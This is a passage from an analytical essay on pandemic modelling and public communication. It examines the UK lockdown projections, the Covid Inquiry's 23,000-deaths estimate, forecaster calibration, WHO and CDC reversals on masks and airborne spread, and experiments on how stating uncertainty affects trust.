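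According to a note on the new slides, the earlier ones had an error in the interquartile ranges, which are meant to contain the middle half of the projected possibilities. The Independent's *Downing Street admits error in graph used to justify lockdown* reports that Downing Street said the ranges had been plotted incorrectly and the central projections had not changed. Downing Street maintained that without action, admissions and deaths would pass their first-wave peaks within weeks.

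There was still an argument for acting after the correction. But people use the top of a range to judge how bad things might get, and the original upper figure was about 50% too high.

### The regulator's complaint in 2020

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the independent body that oversees official statistics, responded with *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* on 5 November, the day the lockdown began. The regulator noted that the government had published the sources for the slides three days after the slides. It also objected that Johnson had cited the reasonable worst case although the government had not shared that model's data and assumptions.

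Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance the same day, warning of "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics" (*Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*). He asked governments to publish the sources of any data along with the slides, to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they referred to it in public, and to release the data behind key decisions.

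The regulator had not judged the quality of the 4,000 projection, although *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* (Osborne, 2020) presented its warning as criticism of the projection. Humpherson (2023) told the Covid Inquiry that his office has no formal role in auditing models. He objected that the public could not check the numbers when they heard them. Whitty later wrote to Clark that detailed data and projection models had gone online on 4 November, ahead of that day's debate in Parliament, so MPs had hours to examine them.

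The Cambridge modellers' curve was badly wrong within weeks, but they had made it for planning, and SPI-M-O's note did not present it as a forecast. Vallance gave the main caveats aloud, and his error was to show an outdated outlier at all. The government was responsible for most of the overconfidence. It used a title that hid a false assumption and a speech that presented a pessimistic planning exercise as what models "now suggest".

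Johnson could have made an accurate announcement that evening by saying that hospital admissions were doubling about every two and a half weeks, and that if this continued, deaths might equal the spring peak by mid-December. If he wanted to mention the scenarios, he could have added that they were pessimistic planning scenarios from before the tiers, with peaks of about 1,900 to more than 4,000 deaths a day, and that the highest curve was already far above the real figures.

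### How 48% became 23,000 deaths

Five years later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a similar mistake in a claim about the past. The executive summary of its November 2025 report says modelling "has established" that first-wave deaths in England "would have been reduced by 48%", or about 23,000, if the government had imposed a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before it did.

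The 48% reduction in deaths came from a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial, and from Ferguson's evidence. The Inquiry calculated the figure of 23,000 deaths itself, by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths under an earlier lockdown from the actual number. The two figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths up to 1 July and about 25,000 under the modelled earlier lockdown. The subtraction is legitimate, but it makes the result look firmer, because 23,000 deaths sounds like a count and a percentage reduction sounds like a model's output.

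The main report had been more careful. It says it is "estimated" that locking down a week earlier "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. A passage quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, says "the evidence suggests" this reduction, while NDTV's *UK's Covid lockdown delay led to 23,000 excess deaths* quotes the Inquiry as writing that "modelling shows" it. These verbs express very different degrees of confidence in the same calculation. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, from the doctors' association BMA, says that an earlier lockdown "would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48 per cent".

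In November 2020, Whitty had warned MPs against this kind of statement. Asked whether a short lockdown that September would have saved thousands of lives, he said he was very cautious about claiming that a given result "would definitely have happened" under a different decision, because so much about the alternative is unknown.

### The regulator's letter of 19 February 2026

Humpherson wrote to Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, on 19 February 2026. The Inquiry's report falls outside the statutory remit of the Office for Statistics Regulation, so his letter was advisory, and in it he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about lockdown. The regulator made two findings about the executive summary.

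It found, first, that the summary overstated the certainty of the estimate. The words "established" and "would have been reduced" could mislead the public, because a model's result depends on assumptions and also has a margin of error that the modellers can calculate.

The other finding concerned which measures the modellers had moved earlier in their hypothetical scenario. The government had asked people to avoid social contact a week before it ordered them to stay at home, and the summary describes moving only the order. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both steps a week earlier, so the voluntary measures began on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. The regulator acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not said this explicitly in their paper.

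Suppose there are 100 new infections a day on 9 March, and that the daily number quadruples in a week when nobody has asked people to change their behaviour and doubles in a week of voluntary measures.

| Sequence of measures | Daily infections when lockdown starts |
|---|---|
| Voluntary measures on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March (what happened) | 800 |
| No voluntary measures, lockdown on 16 March (the summary's description) | 400 |
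| Voluntary measures on 9 March, lockdown on 16 March (the model) | 200 |

In this example, moving only the lockdown halves the infections at its start, and adding an earlier week of voluntary measures halves them again. The real proportions are unknown, but if the voluntary measures reduced infections at all, the same model would give fewer than 23,000 lives saved for the policy that the summary describes.

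### The Inquiry's reply

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and that the summary had not expressed the uncertainty adequately. He attributed this to condensing an 800-page report. He wrote that the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and would publish his letter beside the report.

He did not withdraw the figure. He also stood by the Inquiry's conclusion that the government should have imposed a mandatory lockdown a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. He wrote that Heather Hallett had based that conclusion on all the evidence she heard and had used the model only to illustrate it.

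That is a reasonable defence of the conclusion. If many witnesses gave independent reasons for an earlier lockdown, an overstated number in a summary does not refute them. But the phrase "many thousands" still has to be based on some estimate, and witnesses who relied on the same modelling would not add independent support.

Connah's answer on the voluntary measures was weaker. He noted that the paper had not made the point clear and said that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", but it does change what the 23,000 refers to. The main report's softer wording has the same problem, because "could have" expresses doubt about the size of the effect but still attributes it to the lockdown alone.

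### Heneghan and Jefferson's criticism

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics and longstanding critics of the lockdowns, thought the estimate itself was flawed, not just its wording. Johnston (2026) summarised their argument for GB News in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They said the estimate relied on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading in early March, how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions and how the NHS would have coped. They also objected that it combined the effects of legal restrictions and voluntary changes in behaviour, and that it did not come from a peer-reviewed, replicated study.

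Their objection to combining the two effects is sound and agrees with the regulator's finding. Their claim about untestable assumptions is partly right. Modellers can estimate how fast the virus was spreading from later records of deaths and antibodies, but nobody can observe how people in Britain would have responded to an order to stay at home on 16 March. Many had already cut their travel and contacts before the real order came a week later, which makes its effect even harder to isolate.

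The 48% figure comes from a peer-reviewed paper that Knock and colleagues published in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021, so the complaint about peer review is mistaken, at least for that figure. But peer review does not establish that a counterfactual is true, and the reviewers had not approved the Inquiry's later description of it.

Heneghan and Jefferson also accused the Inquiry of inconsistency for criticising ministers who failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios, then treating a "what if" calculation in its own report as established fact. The comparison is fair, although the 23,000 figure is an estimate of what would have happened in the past, which modellers can constrain with data that did not exist when ministers were looking at scenarios.

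The Inquiry was responsible for the false certainty, since its own main report contained better wording. It shares responsibility for the confusion over the voluntary measures with Knock and colleagues, who had left their alternative unclear. The Inquiry put a number of deaths on that alternative without first establishing what it was. Some of the confidence predated the Inquiry, since Ferguson had said in 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half.

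The summary could have read: "According to one model, England might have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the voluntary measures and the lockdown had each started a week earlier. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved and does not show the effect of an earlier lockdown alone." It should also have given the model's range.

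## Overconfidence and reversals: how to tell an honest change of mind from a bad forecast

A published range helps readers only if the forecaster chose its width well. A range of zero to 67 million British deaths is certain to be right but useless, because it covers every possible outcome. A narrow range sounds precise but can leave out most of the plausible outcomes. To find out who is overconfident, we need a set of forecasts with probabilities attached and a way to score them.

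### Scoring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 75% chance, about 75 should happen. If only 50 happen, the forecaster is overconfident, and if 95 happen, the forecaster is underconfident. The same test applies to ranges. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the answer, so ranges given with 75% confidence should have a coverage of about 75%.

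Coverage alone is easy to cheat. A forecaster could give an absurdly wide range three times out of four and an absurdly narrow one the fourth time, and would score perfectly. Statisticians therefore also use scores that reward informative forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so low scores are good. Suppose a scientist really thinks an event 70% likely. Her expected score depends on what she tells the public:

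- if she says 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- if she says 95%: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

Exaggerating or understating makes her expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is −1.2 if that probability was 30%, −3.0 if it was 5%, and minus infinity if it was zero.

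### British experts in April 2020

Most scientists who spoke in public in 2020 gave no probabilities that anyone could score. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked for probabilities in a survey of 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople. They surveyed nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020, in the third week of the first lockdown. They recruited the experts through social media. Statisticians and mathematical modellers were the largest groups, and 19 of the experts were epidemiologists.

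Everyone gave a best estimate of what four quantities would be at the end of the year, then gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. About three of a calibrated person's four ranges should contain the true value.

| Quantity by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Coverage, experts | Coverage, laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
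| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

On average, the experts' ranges contained the correct answer 1.8 times out of four, compared with 0.5 times for the laypeople's. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so being good with numbers does not explain why the experts did better.

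Most of the experts underestimated COVID-19 deaths, which counts against the idea that scientists habitually exaggerate. In the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, forecasters mostly overestimated deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which four of seven published "best case" predictions still exceeded the final death toll. In both epidemics the ranges were too narrow to include the outcome, which was above them for COVID-19 and below them for Ebola.

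The median layperson's estimate was 20,000 deaths, the same number that Patrick Vallance and Stephen Powis had mentioned in March as a good outcome. Some people may have repeated what they had heard on the news.

The survey is a weaker test than four questions would normally be, because only the number of deaths comes from a count. The researchers calculated infections by dividing deaths by an infection fatality rate that Imperial's team estimated in October 2020, and they took the two fatality rates from the same work. If that estimate was wrong, so were three of the four "true" answers. The researchers also asked for a best estimate before the range, which tends to keep people's ranges close to their first number.

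The experts also answered without preparation and had no particular incentive to be accurate. The modellers on SPI-M-O had better data and more reason to be careful, so 36% is not an estimate of their hit rate.

Still, the result agrees with what psychologists have found elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues describe an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, in which professionals answered questions in their own fields with ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. In all 27 studies, fewer than 90% of the ranges did. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception, but they find out the next day whether they were right, while a pandemic modeller might get that kind of feedback a handful of times in a career.

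Philip Tetlock, who studies political forecasting, found that the experts whom governments and journalists consulted most were more overconfident than the rest. Journalists may prefer people who sound certain, or such people may seek out journalists. If the same is true of epidemiology, viewers in 2020 heard from scientists who were worse calibrated than the 140 in the survey.

### Why a panel did better than its members

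Thomas McAndrew, Nicholas Reich and colleagues got much better coverage in the United States by averaging experts' forecasts. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes their thirteen surveys of infectious disease modellers between February and May 2020, with 15 to 22 respondents each week. Five of the surveys, from 16 March to 4 May, asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The combined range, which was a 90% range in the first four of these surveys and an 80% range in the last, contained the eventual count of 336,802 every time.

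On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. John Ioannidis published his illustrative figure of 10,000 deaths the next day.

The panel's ranges for deaths were very wide. The first started at 6,000, and the one from 30 March went up to 1.7 million. The panel's central estimates, from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, were all too low.

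The width comes from the method. McAndrew and colleagues combined the answers in a linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities for each possible outcome x:

f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E

Here E is the number of experts, and each f on the right is one expert's probability distribution. The variance of the pool equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates. Suppose each expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 20,000 deaths, and their central estimates have a standard deviation of 60,000. The pool's standard deviation is then √(20,000² + 60,000²), or about 63,000, which is about three times each expert's. When confident experts contradict each other, most of them must be wrong, and the pool's wider spread reflects this even if no expert's own distribution does.

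Pooling does not help when everybody makes the same mistake. In the first four surveys, the panel's central forecast of the next week's case count was on average 51% too low. Recchia and colleagues looked at the forecast for 29 March, using figures published at the time. The panel's 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500 cases, but the true count was 139,061, above the highest value that 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible.

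McAndrew and colleagues later reported that their 90% ranges for weekly cases had contained the count in all thirteen surveys. Both findings can be true, because a 90% range is wider than an 80% one, but the perfect record depends on which range is scored. They wonder whether their ranges were "perhaps too broad". Thirteen results are too few to tell, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges would contain all thirteen counts about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 0.25). The five ranges for deaths are even weaker evidence, because they all concern the same number.

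Velma Lopez and colleagues analysed about 9.7 million forecasts of American case numbers that teams sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub between August 2020 and December 2021. The 95% ranges were least reliable when hospitals most needed them, as cases climbed in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In those periods, fewer than half of them contained the actual number of cases.

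Katharine Sherratt and colleagues found something similar at the European hub. Its combined forecast of cases was well calibrated one week ahead but increasingly overconfident at longer horizons. For deaths, the 95% ranges were still well calibrated four weeks ahead, probably because deaths lag infections, whereas cases a month ahead depend on how people behave in the meantime.

### Four reasons to reverse

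Surveys and hubs score numerical forecasts, but public health authorities mostly made flat statements, and some later said the opposite. In a reversal, an expert or authority publicly replaces one confident claim or recommendation with a conflicting one. Critics tend to treat this as proof that the original claim was careless, and the authorities tend to reply that the science changed.

There are four common causes:

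- **New evidence.** The authority can name a finding that arrived between the two statements and was strong enough to change its view.
- **Changed circumstances.** Each statement was right on its own date, because the virus, the supplies or the state of the epidemic had changed.
- **A changed aim.** The authority kept roughly the same view of the facts but gave more weight to something else, or asked for less proof before acting.
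- **Overstatement.** The evidence on the day never justified the confidence of the original claim.

Of the causes of a reversal, only overstatement counts against the scientist as a forecaster, and documents from the time usually show signs of it. The causes often occur together, so it helps to ask how much each contributed.

Advice can reverse with hardly any change of belief. Suppose that the benefit of masks, if they work, is ten times the burden of wearing them. Wearing them is then worthwhile once the chance that they work exceeds 10%. An agency that raises its estimate from 8% to 12% has barely changed its mind, but it should reverse its advice. A flat statement that masks don't work, however, is a claim about the world rather than advice.

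### Face masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public and that health workers needed them. Jenny Harries, then a deputy chief medical officer for England, said on 12 March that wearing a mask in the street was not a good idea for the average person. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April. On 11 May the UK government advised people in England to wear them in enclosed spaces where they couldn't keep their distance, and it made them compulsory on public transport from 15 June.

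The World Health Organization (WHO) left the clearest record of why it changed its advice on masks. On 6 April 2020, its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* did not support general mask-wearing by healthy people. On 5 June, it updated the document and advised governments to encourage masks in places such as shops, buses and crowded housing wherever the virus was spreading in the community.

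When WHO changed its advice on masks in June, it wrote that widespread use by healthy people was still "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". It gave four reasons for the change: studies of people who spread the virus before or without symptoms, observational evidence on masks from several countries, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places. The first two are new evidence, though WHO considered it weak, and the others are reasons to act without better evidence. So WHO mainly lowered the standard of proof it required, and it is fair to ask why that standard had been so high in April for a cheap precaution.

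The June advice also contradicted the early statements less than it appeared to. Adams had been talking about whether a mask protects its wearer. WHO recommended fabric masks to stop infected wearers from spreading the virus, and still wrote that they should not be relied on to protect the wearer. It was also still concerned about shortages, and wanted medical masks kept for health workers and people at high risk wherever supplies were short.

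Adams's tweet is harder to defend, because a lack of good studies showing that masks work is not evidence that they fail. He had a good reason to ask people to leave masks for hospitals, and could have done so without making a claim about effectiveness. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, was later overconfident in the other direction when he told senators on 16 September that a mask was more guaranteed to protect him than a vaccine would be.

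### "NOT airborne"

A respiratory virus can travel in droplets, which fall within a metre or two, or in aerosols, finer particles that hang in the air. Keeping a distance helps against droplets, but ventilation and tight-fitting masks matter more if the virus spreads in aerosols. On 28 March 2020 WHO tweeted: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge…* (2022), Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, uses the tweet as an example of overconfidence.

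WHO's own scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), was more careful than the tweet. It first appeared on 27 March, the day before the tweet, and was revised on 29 March. The revised brief named droplets and contact as the primary routes and accepted that airborne spread might be possible during certain hospital procedures. It also acknowledged that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. An organisation that knows this can't honestly call its own view a fact, though it can say that it disagrees with its peers.

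The evidence in the brief was also thin. Airborne spread "was not reported" in an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases, but this is weak evidence against it unless the investigators could have detected it. A laboratory experiment had found the virus in aerosols for up to three hours. WHO objected that the machine did not produce aerosols the way a human cough does, which is a reasonable objection but leaves open whether the virus spreads through the air.

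WHO changed its position gradually over the following months. In its mask guidance of 5 June, it called aerosol spread outside medical procedures an area of active research. In *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), a brief dated 9 July, it accepted that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By 23 December 2021, in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, it was telling the public that people catch the virus at conversational distance by inhaling airborne particles.

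New evidence accumulated over those 21 months, so part of the change was an honest update. But the tweet was an overstatement even given the evidence available when WHO posted it.

Sandman distinguishes being slow to change your mind, which he regards as ordinary confirmation bias, from being slow to tell people that you have, which he regards as culpable. He complains that WHO changed a web page without drawing attention to it. He suggests several explanations, including WHO's habit of certifying a scientific consensus instead of getting ahead of it, and its fear of seeming alarmist after critics accused it of promoting a "fake pandemic" of swine flu. His wife, Jody Lanard, drafted WHO's 2005 guidelines on communicating about outbreaks. By his account, the member states adopted five of her six principles and rejected the one about acknowledging and apologising for mistakes. His account of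 WHO's motives is partly guesswork, and he says that virus transmission is outside his field.

Britain had a similar delay between belief and advice. The BBC News article *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* quotes records from the group that wrote infection-control guidance for hospitals. In them, Colin Brown of Public Health England said, "Our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed," and advised a precautionary move to FFP3 respirators, which fit tightly and filter fine particles. The group decided against the move, and the guidance changed only in January 2022.

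In its March 2026 report on healthcare systems, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the initial guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact. It recommends that future guidance account for the risk of all plausible routes of transmission. This would limit the damage from overconfidence, because an adviser who thinks aerosol spread is only 20% likely would still have to plan for it.

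### Vaccinated people and transmission

The main trials of the first vaccines measured whether people fell ill, not whether they infected others. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, it said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine prevented transmission. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer for England, warned on 24 January 2021 that vaccinated people might still pass on the virus.

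On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, Redfield's successor at the CDC, said in a television interview that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". A CDC study published that day had found that full vaccination prevented 90% of infections among health workers and other frontline staff. At that rate a tenth of infections still occur, and some of the people infected will infect others. Within days a CDC spokesperson said that Walensky had spoken broadly and that the evidence on transmission was unclear.

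Walensky could have said that vaccinated people were much less likely to catch the virus, and probably less likely to pass it on if they did. That would have been a strong claim, and it would have held up. Public Health England reported in April that people who became infected after one dose were 38% to 49% less likely to infect others in their household.

The later change in the CDC's advice had a different cause. On 13 May the agency told fully vaccinated Americans that they could stop wearing masks in most places. On 27 July it asked them to wear masks indoors again wherever transmission was high. By then the Delta variant had become dominant, and investigators of an outbreak in Massachusetts had found similar amounts of virus in infected people who were vaccinated and those who were not.

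Sandman lists "the virus changed" among the excuses that organisations make for their errors, but in July 2021 it was true. The CDC could still have included a warning in its May advice, because it knew from Alpha's spread across Britain only months before that a new variant could upset its plans.

### What a calibrated believer can do

"The science changed" is a weaker defence than it sounds for someone who was nearly certain. A probability should already allow for what scientists might find out later. Suppose a scientist is 95% sure of a claim today but expects next month's studies to bring her down to 80%. She should say 80% now. Her probability may rise or fall when the studies arrive, but today's probability must equal the average of the values it might take, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

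Calibration limits how often a person can make a complete reversal, say from 95% sure that a claim is true to 5%. If a calibrated scientist makes 380 claims, each with 95% confidence, 361 are true and 19 are false. Later, evidence lowers her confidence in some of them to 5%. If she is still calibrated, 19 of every 20 claims she reverses on are false. She made only 19 false claims, so she can reverse on at most 20 of the 380, or one in 19.

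The same example shows how strong the evidence has to be. It turned up for all 19 of the false claims, and for only one of the 361 true ones. It was therefore 361 times likelier to turn up if a claim was false than if it was true. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general:

- odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio
- 95% is odds of 19 to 1 in favour, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19
- 1/19 = 19 × 1/361

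The limit of one in 19 doesn't depend on the example either. If r is the chance of a reversal, the chance that the claim is both reversed and false is 0.95 × r. That can't exceed the 5% chance that the claim is false, so r is at most 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

Hedging makes a reversal far less embarrassing. To go from 70% confidence in a claim to 5%, a scientist needs evidence only about 44 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. A calibrated scientist could make that change almost a third of the time. If WHO had tweeted that most experts thought COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets, its later statements would have looked like a normal response to new evidence.

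Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the idea into a test that also catches smaller swings. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p that a person gives an event, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is also the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects. They prove that a rational believer's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if, on average, they end up much more certain.

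A single drop from 95% to 5% is a movement of 0.9², or 0.81, but it leaves uncertainty unchanged at 0.0475. Someone who starts at 95% should expect a total movement of only 0.0475 by the time everyone knows the answer, and this drop alone is 17 times that.

Smaller changes add up as well. Someone who starts at 50% and then keeps swinging between 30% and 70% adds 0.16 to their total movement with each swing, without ever becoming more certain. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a rational person who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, which thirteen of these swings would exceed.

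Ordinary forecasters fail this test by a modest margin. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An expert might therefore change their mind because of one small study and later resist a large body of evidence.

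The test cannot identify stubbornness in a single case, because someone whose probability hardly moves may be stubborn or may have received little information, and the numbers look the same. Reversals are therefore easier to criticise than refusals to reverse, although a refusal can do more harm.

The test is also hard to apply to the statements of 2020 and 2021 because the agencies gave no probabilities. Reading "FACT" as 95% is generous. If it meant 99%, a calibrated source could make the same reversal only about once in 95 times. The test applies only to beliefs, so it can't be used to judge WHO's mask advice, which could change without a large change of belief.

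### One reversal and several

A calibrated scientist who makes a single claim with 95% confidence has at most about a 5% chance of reversing it. A scientist who claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will have to reverse 30% of the time, if the truth eventually comes out. One reversal is therefore about six times more likely from the overconfident scientist. This makes it evidence of overconfidence, though a good record could outweigh it.

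As with failed forecasts, the famous cases are a biased sample, because newspapers report reversals and ignore the claims that hold up. A calibrated scientist who makes 20 independent claims with 95% confidence has up to a 64% chance of at least one reversal, so a single famous mistake in a long career is almost no evidence of overconfidence. Four or more reversals in 20 would be much stronger evidence, since a calibrated scientist would have at most about a 2% chance of that many.

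This arithmetic depends on whether the claims are independent. If they are, the probability that all three will be reversed is at most 1 in 6,859 (19³). If all three rely on the same assumption, they will be right or wrong together, and the probability can be as high as 1 in 19. In that case, the three reversals come from one mistake that the public heard about three times. The scientist should still have noticed how much depended on that assumption and been no surer of each claim than of the assumption.

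The reversals on masks and airborne spread were partly of this kind. In early 2020, both the mask advice and the denial of airborne spread relied on the belief that the virus travelled mainly in droplets from people coughing and sneezing. Sandman notes that WHO was equally slow to accept aerosol spread and spread without symptoms, and thinks the two were linked, since people without symptoms give off aerosols but fewer large droplets. The agencies also read one another's guidance, so their agreement in March 2020 was weaker evidence than it seemed, and so were the later reversals by several of them. Walensky's claim about vaccines relied on different data and was a separate error.

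Nobody has a full list of the confident claims these agencies made during the pandemic, so counting their reversals can't show how well calibrated they were overall.

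## What confident claims and reversals did to public trust

In July 2021, a quarter of a panel of 504 UK adults said they had no trust in the government's public health advice, while a tenth recalled feeling that way before the pandemic. Yet the same panel rated the use of epidemic models in policy as more reliable than before, at an average of 6.9 out of ten, up from 6.3. McCabe and Donnelly (2023), in *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, found this difference because they asked about models and government advice separately.

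"Trust" in this research can mean trust in scientists, trust in models, trust in government, or following advice or intending to follow it. A person may trust scientists but doubt their models, distrust the government, and still get vaccinated. So a fall in one of the four is weak evidence of a fall in another.

Surveys record how attitudes changed during the pandemic, but not why. Experiments can identify causes by randomly assigning people to read different messages, but they usually measure reactions within minutes, and often to an invented claim.

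### Ranges and vague warnings

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to put people off. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

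The table compares the pooled results with those of people who were shown no uncertainty. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| What readers saw | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that if we randomly pick one reader who saw the warning and one who didn't, the first will trust the number less about 65% of the time. For an effect of −0.15, it is about 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source.

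The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the headline figure of 3.9% did not change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range given with a number, and readers hardly noticed. Doubling it did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. Many pandemic ranges were too narrow, and this result suggests that modellers could have widened them without immediately losing much trust, at least among readers who had no other range to compare.

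All of these numbers described the present or the past, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested a real forecast in May 2020. They told 2,309 UK adults about Covid deaths, and half read Imperial's forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding the forecast's range, 371 to 1,081, did not significantly affect trust in the number or its producers. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not change trust in its producers.

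The range may not have reduced trust in the modellers because readers skipped over it, in which case they also learned nothing from it. People who saw the range did not rate the forecast as any more uncertain than people who saw only the 591 did.

Kerr and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in an experiment with 10,519 people across 12 countries. They used an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Including the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on trust in the source.

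These averages include people who reacted in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Why the American results differ

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. In one, people who saw projected Covid deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number did. Kerr and colleagues cite this result among the mixed findings of earlier research, but in their own experiments a range did not significantly lower trust in the source.

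The British experiment also included a forecast of deaths, so the difference can't be due to one team asking about facts and the other about forecasts. One likely reason is that Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people responsible for one number. The British experiment could also have missed a small effect, because its sample was only large enough to reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more.

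Politics may also explain some of the difference. By May 2020 American politicians were arguing about the models along party lines, and Kreps and Kriner found that the effect of criticism depended on who made it. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that support for science fell among people who read that some Democratic governors had questioned the models' accuracy. The same sentence about Republican governors had little negative effect, and it made Democrats more supportive of science. A real quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, cut support for using models to guide reopening by 13%.

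Kriner's explanation is that people expected Republicans to attack the models and discounted their criticism, whereas criticism from Democrats surprised them. If that is right, doubts from a fellow modeller should reduce trust more than those from a consistent opponent of lockdowns, although the experiments did not test this.

How people react to uncertainty also depends on its cause. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns review earlier research in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* and conclude that people react worst when they hear that experts disagree and are bothered much less by limited data. This gives committees such as SPI-M-O a reason to publish a single agreed view, even though the range of expert views helps show how much anyone knows.

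Prior beliefs may also matter. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, propose that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more among people who already agree with the evidence, because it weakens a claim they like. Van der Bles and colleagues, however, had found that people with positive and negative views of immigration reacted in much the same way to uncertainty in immigration figures.

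Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things through rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation itself was fairly certain, but it should apply to a pandemic forecast made a month ahead.

### When a confident claim fails

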